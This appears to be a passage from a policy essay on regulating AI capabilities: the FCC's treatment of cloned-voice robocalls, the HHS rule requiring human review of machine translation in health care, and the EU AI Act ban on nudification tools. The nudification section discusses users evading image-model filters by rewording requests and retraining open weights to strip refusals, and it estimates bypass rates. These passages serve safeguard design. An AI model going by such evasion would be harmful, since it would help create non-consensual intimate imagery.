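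The ban also doesn't cover a scammer who speaks live. In 2026 a federal court dismissed an artificial-voice claim because the only caller in the complaint had spoken live, according to TCPAWorld's *NO ROBOTS, NO MERCY* (2026). Calls that mix human and artificial speech are harder to classify. In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the ban covers only how a call begins, not a recording that comes with it. The case concerned a video attached to a text message, according to Mondaq's summary. Burr & Forman's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call* reports that a trial court in Illinois had already reached a similar result for a recording played after a live operator started the call.

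These two decisions leave a serious gap for fraud. Suppose a man rings a grandfather, introduces himself as a lawyer, and then puts the "granddaughter" on the line in a cloned voice. If courts follow the same reasoning, the artificial-voice ban does not apply because the call began with a human voice, though the call is still fraud. No court appears to have settled whether the ban covers software that changes a live speaker's voice into somebody else's. The commissioners' remark that no person is speaking does not apply to such software, because a person is speaking. Their other reason, that cloning "artificially simulates a human voice", does apply, and so does the soundboard ruling.

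Criminals will not ask for consent. The commissioners hoped that the rule would at least make people cautious about AI calls they had not agreed to, but listeners often fail to recognise an AI call. Legitimate companies have much more reason to comply. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* warns them that damages of up to 1,500 dollars a call can add up across a class action. An overseas gang with no address to sue does not face that risk. So the ruling probably does more to limit unwanted AI sales calls than to prevent voice-cloning fraud.

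### McLaughlin and the courts since

The ruling lost some of its authority in June 2025, when the Supreme Court held, 6–3, that trial judges are not bound by the FCC's reading of the TCPA. McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates had sued McKesson, a healthcare company, over unsolicited fax advertisements. During the case, the FCC decided that an online fax service was not a "telephone facsimile machine" under the TCPA, and the trial judge considered himself bound by that reading. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That District Courts Are Not Bound By Agency Interpretations* (2025) explains that appeals courts had disagreed about whether trial judges had to follow an FCC order once the 60-day period for challenging it in an appeals court had passed. Trial judges must now interpret the statute themselves, while giving the agency's view "appropriate respect".

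*McLaughlin* has had little practical effect on AI voices so far. TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) argues that a company could plausibly deny that speech generated during a conversation is "prerecorded", but not that it is "artificial", and the statute requires only one of the two. The conclusion is sound, but the article relies too heavily on the technology being called artificial intelligence, which doesn't settle what Congress meant. A stronger reason is that computers already spoke in synthetic voices in 1991, when Congress passed the statute, Stephen Hawking's being the most famous. "Artificial voice" therefore had an ordinary meaning that naturally covers cloned speech. No court appears to have rejected the FCC's reading since *McLaughlin*. The later judgment against Kramer applied the statute to a cloned voice, but it is a weak precedent because nobody argued the other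 side.

Recent cases about text messages show how courts could depart from the FCC's reading of the law on AI voices. The FCC has long treated texts as calls. In February 2026 a federal judge in Georgia considered the question "with fresh eyes" and dismissed a TCPA claim because "telephone call" did not cover texts in 1991, before texting existed, according to *TCPA Tracker March April 2026* (2026). The same publication reports that a Maryland court refused to apply the written-consent standard, which the FCC's ruling also requires for AI marketing calls. In July the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held that texts are not calls under the do-not-call provisions. The Ninth Circuit had held in January that they are calls under the robocall provisions. Holland & Knight (2026) stresses that claims about artificial voices are unaffected. But companies now know that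 they can challenge an FCC interpretation in any trial court.

The agency itself has done little more about AI voices. In August 2024 the FCC (2024) proposed specific rules on AI calls through the full rulemaking procedure, and it has apparently not finished them, whereas the declaratory ruling took less than three months from inquiry to release. In October 2025 the commissioners voted to consider proposals to "simplify, streamline, or eliminate" several TCPA rules, according to Hutnik and Wainwright's *Look Who's Calling* (2025). They had already dropped a proposal to repeal the duty to stop calling people who ask, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed rule change would have ended the right to tell robocallers*.

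In 2026 the FCC has focused mostly on carriers. In April its chairman proposed removing from American networks the phone companies that enable illegal robocalls, and in July the FCC (2026) proposed stricter conditions for the database in which carriers must register. This approach looks more promising against fraud, because a carrier can block a call without knowing whether the voice is real.

### A test for stretching an old statute

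A regulator can use the FCC's experience on other capabilities by asking three questions before announcing that an old law applies.

**Do the statute's words cover the capability?** Since *McLaughlin*, an American agency has to expect judges to interpret the words independently, perhaps as people understood them when the law passed. Words that describe what the victim experiences tend to keep applying as technology changes better than words that name a device. An online service could fall outside "telephone facsimile machine" while doing the same job as a fax machine, but a voice is artificial whatever software produces it. The regulator should also test the words against borderline cases, such as a call that starts with a human, because offenders will find those quickly.

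Even if an existing law applies, its remedy may not fit the harm. The TCPA gives people a right to refuse calls and to claim damages afterwards. That suits a nuisance caused by a business with a known address, which is roughly the problem Congress faced in 1991, but not a theft that is over in ten minutes. A neighbouring statute may offer a better remedy, as the caller-ID rules did against Lingo, so it is worth checking every law that could apply to the conduct, not just the one whose wording matches best. If none of them stops the loss or reaches anyone who can pay, the regulator still needs a new law.

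A later commission, an appeals court, any trial judge with a suitable case, or Congress could overturn the FCC's ruling. An agency relying on an interpretation this easy to overturn should treat it as temporary and ask the legislature to write it into the statute while the facts are fresh. But a partial amendment can weaken the case for coverage elsewhere in the statute. In 2018 Congress added text messages to the TCPA's caller-ID provisions but left the do-not-call provisions alone. Foley & Lardner's *The Seventh Circuit to Issue First Appellate Decision* (2026) explains that this counted against the plaintiffs eight years later, since Congress had evidently known how to include texts when it wanted to. If Congress writes AI voices into one part of the TCPA, it should check every other part where it wants them covered.

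## Setting conditions on a use: machine translation

When a capability is useful but its errors can hurt people, a regulator can allow it with conditions. Criminals use machine translation to reach victims in new languages, but hospitals also use it to tell patients how to take their medicine, and the danger there is a mistranslation. American health regulators addressed that danger with a one-sentence rule, 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), which requires a qualified human translator to review some machine translations.

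The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added the sentence in 2024 to a much older duty. Federal law has banned discrimination by national origin in federally funded programmes since 1964, and Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform, applies the ban across health care. *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025) explains that national origin can include a person's language. It reports that over 25.6 million people in the United States have limited English, and that the rules bind almost everyone who operates in the health system, from hospitals to insurers.

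### What the rule requires

*Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulation, requires a qualified human translator to check a machine translation in any of three cases: when the original is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or "meaningful access" to care, when the translation has to be accurate, or when the original contains "complex, non-literal or technical language". "Take one tablet twice a day" contains no difficult words, but its translation needs a review because changing "twice" to "three times" could harm somebody.

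Nguyen (2026), in *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, observes that many health documents will meet at least one condition. It is hard to think of a clinical document that wouldn't, since even an appointment reminder has to give the right day. Nguyen reports that HHS nonetheless declined a commenter's request to require review of everything, and also declined to make hospitals tell patients when they had used machine translation.

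The reviewer must have demonstrated proficiency in both written languages, know the specialised vocabulary and keep the patient's information confidential. A nurse who only describes herself as fluent in Spanish does not qualify. The definition doesn't specify an exam or licence, so hospitals have some freedom to decide what counts as proof.

In its guidance letter *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), the HHS Office for Civil Rights defines machine translation broadly, as automated, text-based translation that works instantly between various languages. The 2022 proposal also said that the software might accept or produce audio and that no qualified human translator took part, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. Both versions describe what the software does without specifying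 how it works, so the rule covers chatbots as well as Google Translate, and HHS didn't have to amend it when hospital staff began to use chatbots.

The review requirement applies less clearly to speech. Youdelman and de Kervor think it covers speech-based translation, while Nguyen thinks the regulations neither clearly include nor clearly exclude AI interpreting. But a separate paragraph requires hospitals to offer a "qualified interpreter" when a patient needs one. HHS defines that interpreter as someone who follows the profession's ethics, a definition that software alone would have trouble meeting.

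A chatbot can also write discharge instructions in Spanish from the patient's record, without first producing an English version. The review requirement refers to an "underlying text" and to "source documents", so a hospital could argue that nothing had been translated. If that argument succeeded, the hospital would still owe the patient accurate language help under the general duty, but nobody would have to check the instructions before the patient took them home.

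### The guidance of December 2024

The non-binding letter explains how HHS would apply the rule. In an emergency, a paramedic with no other language help may use machine translation while somebody finds an interpreter, but a qualified translator must check the output as soon as practicable. Where no review is necessary, HHS advises warning patients that the translation may contain errors, though seven months earlier it had refused to require such a notice.

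In that part of the letter, HHS mistakenly wrote that review is unnecessary where the text is not critical, accuracy is not essential "or" the language is not complex. Read literally, this would let a hospital skip the review of a dosage instruction because the words are simple. The regulation prevails over the letter, and it requires review if the text is critical, accuracy is essential or the language is complex.

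### How often machine translation goes wrong

HHS had reviewed the research for its 2022 proposal and concluded that every study found error rates "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings". Slator points out that some of that research was old. The studies dated from 2013 to 2021, and a 2018 review among them covered work from 2006 to 2016, before neural networks took over the field. The newest study found that neural translation had improved a great deal and that medical jargon was no longer the main problem. The dangerous errors now came from ordinary words whose meaning depends on context, and these are harder to spot because the sentence looks fine.

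Slator also cites a 2020 review of published research that found no documented case of machine translation causing serious harm in health care. This offers limited reassurance, because a patient who takes the wrong dose after a bad translation may never learn why they fell ill, and a hospital has little reason to record which software produced the leaflet. The finding does mean that HHS was acting on error rates rather than a count of injuries.

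Two studies of emergency-department instructions suggest how large the problem was at the time. *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019) covers 647 sentences from 100 patients' instructions. Google Translate translated 92% of them accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. Most of the mistakes were harmless, but 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones could have caused significant harm.

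Those percentages are per sentence, but patients receive whole documents. If errors are independent and a sheet has six or seven sentences, a 2% risk per sentence gives about a 12% chance of at least one dangerous sentence, and an 8% risk gives about 42%. Errors probably cluster in difficult documents, which would lower both figures. A supplier who quotes an accuracy rate should still have to say whether it is a percentage of sentences, documents or another unit.

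*A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) compared more languages. Volunteers judged that 82.5% of 400 translated statements kept the overall meaning. The rate was 94% for Spanish and 55% for Armenian. One Armenian translation changed advice to take ibuprofen for pain into advice to take an anti-tank missile.

A patient would laugh at the missile and ask again. A plausible wrong number is worse.

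Both studies tested software that is now at least five years old, and the language models of late 2026 almost certainly make fewer mistakes, at least in Spanish. It would therefore be wrong to base a rule today on the 2019 or 2021 figures. The gap between languages is a safer guide, because these systems learn from existing text, and far less of it is in Armenian than in Spanish. A hospital that wants to rely on a current model needs results for that model in each language its patients read, because an average across languages will mostly reflect the most widely used ones.

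### When a review pays for itself

A review is worth its cost when

error rate × share of errors caught × harm per error > cost of review

Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of errors, an error does $400 of harm on average, and a review costs $10 per document. If 5% of documents contain an error, the review prevents $18 of harm per document and is worth its cost. If better software cuts the error rate to 0.5%, the same review prevents only $1.80 of harm, less than a fifth of its cost. The review breaks even at an error rate of about 2.8%.

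| Errors per document | Average harm per error | Harm prevented per review | Net benefit of a 10-dollar review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $400 | $18.00 | $8.00 |
| 0.5% | $400 | $1.80 | −$8.20 |
| 0.5%, including one grave error | $20,392 | $91.76 | $81.76 |

The last row shows how one grave error can dominate an average. Suppose a hospital translates 10,000 documents and 50 contain an error. Forty-nine of these errors cost 400 dollars each, and one leads to an injury that costs a million dollars. The average harm per error is over 20,000 dollars, and the review is worth about nine times its price. Even a reviewer who caught the grave error only half the time, but caught all the others, would prevent about 52 dollars of harm per document.

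The hospital would probably not discover this by testing. If it checked a sample of 200 translations, it would expect to find one error, almost certainly ordinary, and the sample would have only a 2% chance of including the document that injures somebody. The hospital would conclude in good faith that reviews were a waste of money. So HHS had a good reason to tie the requirement to the document's purpose rather than a measured error rate, since the stakes of a consent form are clear before anyone translates it.

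Some losses also don't have a sensible price. A patient who signs a consent form without understanding it has lost the right to refuse the operation, even if the operation goes well.

Another reason for a rule is that the hospital pays for the review, while the patient suffers most of the harm from translation errors. A hospital that considered only its own budget would review too little, even when the benefits of review clearly exceeded its cost.

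Plenty of hospital text is standard, such as a leaflet on caring for stitches, and one 10-dollar review covers every copy. Even at a 0.5% error rate, that review pays for itself by the sixth patient. Review costs more per patient for text written for one person, where a wrong name, dose or date also matters most.

### The cost of waiting for a translator

Review takes time. The regulation requires language help to be both "accurate and timely", but a hospital that sends a discharge sheet to a translator at eleven at night may have to choose between the two. In the first row of the table, review has a net benefit of 8 dollars, so if the delay does more than 8 dollars of harm, the patient would have been better off with the unchecked translation.

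When no reviewer is available, the choice is between an unchecked translation and a page in English. At a 5% error rate and $400 of harm per error, the expected harm from the unchecked translation is $20. An English page that the patient can't read could easily do more harm. There is fairly good evidence that language barriers matter. Becker's Hospital Review's *What the new U.S. civil rights language access report means for healthcare* cites a survey of adults with limited English who had recently used health care, in which 30% had trouble understanding a provider's instructions and 27% had trouble filling a prescription or knowing how to use it.

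The article summarises a report that the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, a federal advisory body, sent to the president and Congress in May 2026. One of the article's two writers works for an interpreting company, which has an interest in the answer, but the commissioners approved the report unanimously, according to the commission's *USCCR Releases Report on Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency*. They recommended human review of AI translation and found that health providers struggle to find qualified translators for less common languages.

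The main difficulty with the rule is that the software is probably weakest in the languages with the fewest translators, so the patients who most need a review are the least likely to get one promptly. Read strictly, the rule leaves speakers of small languages with nothing in writing, but dropping it gives them the least reliable translations, unchecked.

The rule is less harsh than that in practice, because the hospital must still offer an interpreter, who can read the sheet aloud over the phone. That helps on the night, but leaves the patient without a written translation to check the next morning. It would be better to extend the approach HHS takes to emergencies. Where no qualified translator is available within a few hours, the hospital would hand over the machine translation with a warning, have an interpreter go through the doses and dates, and send a corrected copy after the review.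 HHS could do most of this in guidance, but an amendment would be safer because the regulation has no exception for rare languages.

Some states rely on disclosure. Texas requires providers to disclose the use of AI in health care, Nguyen reports, and California requires a disclaimer on AI communications that no human has reviewed. Disclosure is cheap and causes no delay. But a warning that the text may contain errors does little for someone who can't read the original, unless it also includes instructions for reaching an interpreter. A California bill, AB 1242, would instead exclude unreviewed AI from the legal definition of a translation. It was before the state Senate in May 2026.

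### Whether the rule still stands

The review requirement is still law, although the current administration has withdrawn much of what surrounded it. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation, but only where they extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. The list of affected provisions in the Federal Register (2026) does not include the translation section. HHS said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against national-origin discrimination.

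In March 2025, President Trump made English the official language and revoked an older order on language access, and the Justice Department then withdrew its guidance (Federal Register, 2025). The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* stresses that the order applies to federal agencies and leaves the duties of federally funded providers unchanged. HHS rescinded several of its own documents in January 2026, but the translation letter is not listed in the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Notice of Rescission of Office for Civil Rights Documents*.

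Two later developments could matter more. In July 2026 HHS changed its regulations under the 1964 law to end liability for policies that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. The announcement does not mention Section 1557 or language access. But hospitals that hand out bad translations rarely mean to discriminate, so a hospital facing a penalty might now argue that the review requirement exceeds the law behind it. HHS also plans to propose new Section 1557 rules. Center for Reproductive Rights' *Trump administration releases the long overdue 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026) expects them to concern sex discrimination. HHS appears not to have published the text yet.

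Enforcement is weaker. HHS can investigate, and patients can sue in some circumstances, but no published case appears to have been decided on the machine-translation sentence. Recent agreements about communication in hospitals, such as the one HHS Office for Civil Rights (2026) reached in Pennsylvania in September, concern deaf patients. Patients have no way of noticing that a leaflet is mistranslated, as a deaf patient would notice that no interpreter came, so complaints will not reveal much. HHS would learn more by asking hospitals for a sample of their translations and the name of whoever reviewed each one.

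### Courts, asylum and the EU exemption

Legal settings have the same problem, with rights at stake instead of health. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a Kansas trooper used Google Translate to ask a driver for permission to search his car. The Spanish translation was closer to a question about looking for the car. The judge excluded the drug evidence because the government had not shown that the driver understood what he was agreeing to. An old rule on consent was enough here, and it gave the police a reason to use an interpreter next time.

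Asylum seekers often have no such protection against a bad translation. *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims*, a 2023 article on the news site Rest of World, describes a Pashto speaker whose claim an American court rejected. She had told interviewers that she went through one event alone, but her written statement seemed to mention other people. A human translator later found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we". The error contributed to the loss of her case, though an accuracy test would have scored it as trivial. American immigration rules do require a translator to certify that a submitted translation is complete and accurate, and that they are competent to make it. This condition is technology-neutral, since somebody has to sign however the draft was produced, but it works only if that person has read both versions.

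The EU's AI Act takes the opposite approach to translation. It places heavy duties on AI systems in sensitive fields, including some that help officials examine asylum claims, but Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk. A system can qualify if it only performs a preparatory task. Recital 53, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the translation of initial documents as an example, on the ground that such work has very little effect on the assessment that follows. Providers decide for themselves whether a system is exempt and must document the decision.

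The exemption makes sense for a tool that helps an official sort a pile of foreign-language letters. It is much harder to defend when the initial document is the applicant's own statement, because the official judges her credibility from the translated words. The Act still requires that the system not materially influence the outcome, and a regulator could use that condition to deny the exemption to a tool that translates testimony. The question would be easier under the American health rule, because a statement on which someone's asylum claim depends is plainly critical to their rights, so a qualified translator would have to read it first.

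## Writing the definition: the EU ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent

Machine translation is useful, so hospitals can keep using it if somebody checks it. Software that turns a photo of a clothed colleague into a realistic nude without her agreement has no benefit worth keeping, so lawmakers may prefer a ban to a set of conditions. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Few people dispute the aim, but the software is hard to define because an image model that can make these nudes can also retouch wedding photos.

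### Two ways to get the definition wrong

A definition is under-inclusive if it misses software that causes the harm and over-inclusive if it catches software that doesn't.

A ban on tools "designed to" undress people would cover "nudification" apps, which exist for this purpose. It would miss a general image model that does the same thing on request, since nobody designed the model for it. The owner of a nudification app could also easily avoid the ban by calling the product a photo editor.

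A ban on any system able to make intimate images of people without their consent would cover nearly every general image model on the market. These models learn what bodies look like from enormous collections of pictures, and many can combine a body with the face in an uploaded photo. Filters make such images less likely but don't rule them out.

| Definition | App sold for undressing people | General model without a working filter | General model with a good filter |
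|---|---|---|---|
| "Designed to" make the images | Banned | Legal | Legal |
| "Able to" make the images | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| EU text | Banned | Banned | Legal |

The EU covers the last row by combining a test of purpose with a test of safeguards. It had accumulated reasons to try this over the previous year.

### From Grok to Article 5

In late December 2025 the social network X gave its built-in chatbot, Grok, the ability to edit pictures. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) reports that users quickly flooded X with sexualised fakes of women and girls. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports thousands of nude images, some showing minors. X eventually blocked Grok from undressing real people.

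Regulators opened investigations of X almost at once under data protection law and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA can require X to remove an illegal image or assess the risks of a new feature, but it applies only to platforms and search engines, so a standalone nudification app may fall outside it. The AI Act required a label on deepfakes, but a label does little to help someone whose fake nude is circulating. Michael McNamara, an MEP who co-led the European Parliament's work on the ban, told Euronews (2026) that there had been "a big lack of legal certainty".

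Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, were already negotiating the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to simplify the AI Act. According to Child Helpline International's *EU Agrees to Ban AI Nudifying Tools and AI-Generated CSAM*, child-protection groups, which had been calling for a global ban on nudifying apps, saw the bill as a chance to add to Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices. In comments published by the Council of the EU (2026), one government supported action but warned against delaying the rest of the bill. Negotiators reached a deal in May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026).

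AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* argues that the Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of prohibitions, and that a popular ban drew attention away from a bill that delayed other safeguards. The complaint about procedure is fair, but the ban took effect a little over eleven months after the Grok images appeared, which is very quick for EU legislation. That speed was possible because a suitable bill was already under way.

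### What the text covers

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to Article 5(1). Point (ba) concerns realistic images, video, audio "or similar material" that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. Point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material, as a 2011 EU directive defined it.

Both points ban placing such a system on the market, putting it into service and using it for the forbidden purpose. They do not mention building one, and recital 12 of the regulation confirms that providers may still develop the technical ability to generate or alter images. *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices* notes that systems already on sale on 2 December are not exempt.

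**Consent.** The person's consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and must cover the particular generation or manipulation. Agreeing to pose for a nude photograph is not consent to have software turn it into a video. Parliament's draft, quoted in Slaughter and May's *AI Omnibus Update* (2026), required only "consent". In *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) had asked for a stricter definition of this kind. They also wanted apps to obtain consent for nearly every edited image of a real person, with exceptions for art and satire. Lawmakers sensibly left that out, since it would have applied even to brightening a group photo.

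**Realism.** An image is realistic if it shows the person's face, voice or body in a credible way. The setting can be absurd, and the body need not match the person's real one, so a convincing nude of a politician on the moon counts. Cartoons and physically impossible bodies do not. Recital 12 leaves unclear whether the ban covers a photographic face on a photographic nude body with a third arm, since the face is credible but the body is impossible.

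The intimate parts listed in Recital 12 are the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. A realistic picture of someone in underwear or swimwear is outside the ban if it reveals none of these and shows no sexual activity. Seck and Maier noted in March that many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis and might therefore escape the proposed bans. The final text has the same gap, so it does not help the women in those pictures. Lawmakers left the gap because a rule covering swimwear would also cover clothing shops' virtual fitting rooms.

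Paragraph 1b excludes manipulation that neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor alters the nature of a sexual act. Recital 12 gives as examples improving the contrast, changing the background and adding a text heading. The exclusion protects ordinary photo editing, but it also appears to exempt someone who edits a real nude photo of a former partner to set it in her office and add her name as a heading. Privacy law or criminal law would have to deal with that, and the regulation leaves both in place.

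The paragraph applies only to intimate images of adults, not to child sexual abuse material. For that material, consent is no defence, and the material need not depict a real child. The one exception is for people with a legal right to handle it under national law, such as police investigators. Recital 13 extends this exception to testers who check whether a system complies, but because the exception depends on national law, a company that tests in several countries has to check the law in each.

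### When a provider breaks the law

On its own, point (ba) looks like an "able to" ban. Paragraph 1a narrows it. A provider breaks the law in only two situations.

The first is simple: making the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose.

The second covers systems built for something else, and has three parts:

1. The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make the forbidden output a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A provider should expect trouble from a model trained on pornography that lets users upload photos. "Reproducible" appears to exclude a freak result that nobody can obtain again.
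2. Users can get that output without "significant technical modification" of the system. Rewording a request is clearly not a modification of this kind.
3. The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent the output and correct misuse that the provider observes or hears about.

All three have to be true, so a provider can sell a model capable of making the images if its safeguards are good enough.

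Recital 12 lists what those safeguards could include. Developers can remove certain images from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, check a user's prompt before the model runs, and scan the picture before anyone sees it. They can also restrict what accounts may do, look for patterns of abuse and act on complaints. Under the recital, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The article is stricter, since it refers to safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output. A recital helps courts to interpret an article but cannot override it, so a provider who relies on the softer wording takes a risk.

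### The separate test for users

A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. Under Recital 12, a designer who uses a badly protected image model to draw furniture does not break the law, though the model's provider does. Nor does a deployer whose system produces the material by accident. A deployer who tricks a well-protected model into undressing somebody in an image without their consent does break the law, though the provider may not have.

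The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photo is probably not a deployer, so the ban on use probably doesn't apply to him and criminal law has to cover his case. An EU directive on violence against women will require every member state to criminalise such images from 2027, but the wording that Seck and Maier quote covers producing an image and then making it accessible to the public. It may not cover someone who makes an image and only keeps it on a phone.

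In practice, the ban acts mostly on providers. McNamara described this as "stopping it at source" in a statement quoted in Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). This is the main difference from the American Take It Down Act, which concerns the publication and removal of images. Britain also targets the tools, but through separate criminal offences. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on these offences.

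### Three hard cases

The provider of a dedicated undressing app promises on its website to remove the clothes from any photo. The app's intended purpose is to make the banned material, so the provider has broken the law whatever filters it adds.

The owner then rewrites the website, calls the app an "AI body editor" and adds a box that users tick to confirm they have permission. The intended purpose is now arguable, but the app fails the safeguards test because the forbidden output is still foreseeable and reproducible, and a tick from the person uploading the photo is no evidence that the person in it agreed. Under a "designed to" ban, this owner would have had a fair chance in court.

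An app that made nude images only of consenting people would be legal. Under Recital 12, such a service should collect consent reliably and be able to demonstrate it. It could do this by matching the uploaded photo against a live video of the person depicted. Seck and Maier warn that such checks carry privacy risks, particularly for sex workers, and a leak of a database linking faces and identities to nude images would be very harmful.

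When nobody intended a general image model to undress people, whether the ban covers it depends on its safeguards. If users often get past its filter by rewording their requests, the output is foreseeable and reproducible without anyone modifying the model.

How good must the filter be? Suppose it stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent. A user who tries 100 times gets at least one image with probability

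1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If the provider suspends accounts after five attempts, the probability falls to

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 5%

Both calculations use the same filter, so the difference comes from the limits on accounts, which is a good reason for recital 12 to list them alongside technical filters. The real figures would be worse, because determined users will open new accounts and a trick that works once usually works again. Even with the limit, about 4,900 of every 100,000 people who try would succeed. The regulation doesn't settle whether that is "reliable", and no percentage would settle it for every product.

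The duty to correct misuse makes the case easier to decide. A provider who knows that a certain phrase defeats the filter but doesn't block it for two months would be hard to defend, while one who blocks each new trick within days has a much better argument, even if users keep finding more. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann similarly argue that the law should not ban systems whose safeguards people can bypass only with considerable effort.

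Suppose a company removes sexual images from a model's training data, trains the model to refuse requests for them, and releases the weights for anyone to download. Someone else then trains the model further on pornography and puts the new version online as an undressing tool.

The second developer is the provider of a system made for the forbidden purpose and has broken the law. The original company probably hasn't, because the output required a significant technical modification. This is close to Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann's proposal to put liability on whoever removes the protection.

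The answer changes if the only safeguard was a separate filter that a user can switch off by deleting one line of code. That would be hard to call a significant modification, so the original company could be liable for the model it released. The clause rewards companies that build protection into the model itself, which is probably its best feature.

The rules for what happens after release are weaker. A company can't recall copies of a model that people have downloaded. Recital 12 acknowledges this and calls only for corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider distributed the system, naming open-source releases as an example. So a company that gives its model away has less to do after release than one that keeps its model behind a website, which has to watch for misuse and fix it. Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open models add considerable risk for this kind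 of image. A stricter rule would require more testing before release when correction afterwards is impossible.

A company that publishes only a bare model might also argue that the ban doesn't apply, because the ban covers AI "systems". Under the AI Act, a model is a component that becomes a system only when something more is added, such as a user interface. Recital 12 mentions open-source releases, which suggests that lawmakers expected the ban to reach at least some of them, but the question is unsettled.

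### Is "reasonable and adequate" too vague?

The phrase "reasonable and adequate" doesn't specify what a provider must do to avoid a large fine. Seck and Maier made this objection to the March drafts, which referred to effective safeguards without explaining which ones would be sufficient. Uncertainty can also harm people who have done nothing wrong, because a nervous provider will block too much. The easiest way to avoid illegal nudity is to refuse all nudity, including in life drawing and breastfeeding advice.

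The usual reply is that a precise list would quickly become outdated. If lawmakers had required a particular filter in 2026, providers could have complied with the law by installing it long after users had learned to defeat it. A standard tied to the state of the art becomes stricter as safeguards improve, without amendment. The drawback is that a product can become illegal even though its code hasn't changed.

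I find the reply convincing as far as the article goes, but it doesn't excuse the shortage of guidance.

The European Commission announced draft guidelines in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* on 2 December, the day the ban took effect, with comments open until 8 January 2027. Providers therefore had no draft to read before they had to comply.

Seck and Maier suggested requiring providers to explain how their safeguards work and how well they expect them to perform, in enough detail for independent experts to check. The new provisions do not require this. The guidelines could partly make up for it by describing a standard test, with a fixed number of attempts per account and a fixed set of known tricks, and by asking providers to publish their results. That would give companies a clear target, and the Commission could update the set of tricks without going back to Parliament.

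### Penalties and the first days

The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudification business with a turnover of 2 million euros therefore risks a fine of at most 140,000 euros. This rule protects start-ups from ruinous fines, but it also means that the companies most likely to break the law on purpose face the smallest maximum fines. Orders to withdraw a system from the market will matter more to them. Member states may also punish the same conduct under national criminal law, provided that nobody is punished twice for one offence.

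Enforcement has started slowly. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports research for Green members of the European Parliament, which found nine of the ten largest nudification sites still online in the EU the day the ban took effect. The tenth, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to have gone. The ten sites had over 38 million visits worldwide in October, including more than six million from the EU.

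One day is too short to judge a law, but better wording wouldn't have closed those sites, because every definition in the table clearly covers them. Some countries lack an authority with the power to act. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*, published by Tech Policy Press before the ban applied, quotes a Luxembourg regulator as saying it could not enforce the AI Act until the country's parliament passed a national law. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework, The Brussels Times reports.

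### What a drafter could reuse

Much of the structure would work for another capability, most obviously voice cloning. The ban already covers some voice cloning, since sexual audio in a real person's cloned voice falls under point (ba).

| Element | Intimate-image ban | Possible voice-cloning rule |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Realistic intimate material of an identifiable person | Realistic speech in an identifiable person's voice |
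| Consent | Explicit, for that image | Explicit, for that use of the voice |
| Provider's liability | Forbidden purpose, or foreseeable output without adequate safeguards | The same |
| User's liability | Purpose of making the material | Purpose of deceiving or exploiting somebody |
| Exclusions | Invented people, cartoons, minor edits | Invented voices, obvious parody |

The row on users needs the most care. Making an intimate image of someone without their consent is nearly always wrong in itself, so the EU could define the offence by the output and the lack of consent. But a satirist may copy a prime minister's voice for a sketch, and the prime minister is unlikely to consent. A voice rule that used the EU's user test unchanged would also cover legitimate uses like this, so the drafter has to add an intention to deceive.

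Consent would be easier to check for voice cloning, however. A cloning service can ask the speaker to read a random sentence aloud and compare the recording with the uploaded sample, which is far less intrusive than proving who appears in a nude photograph.

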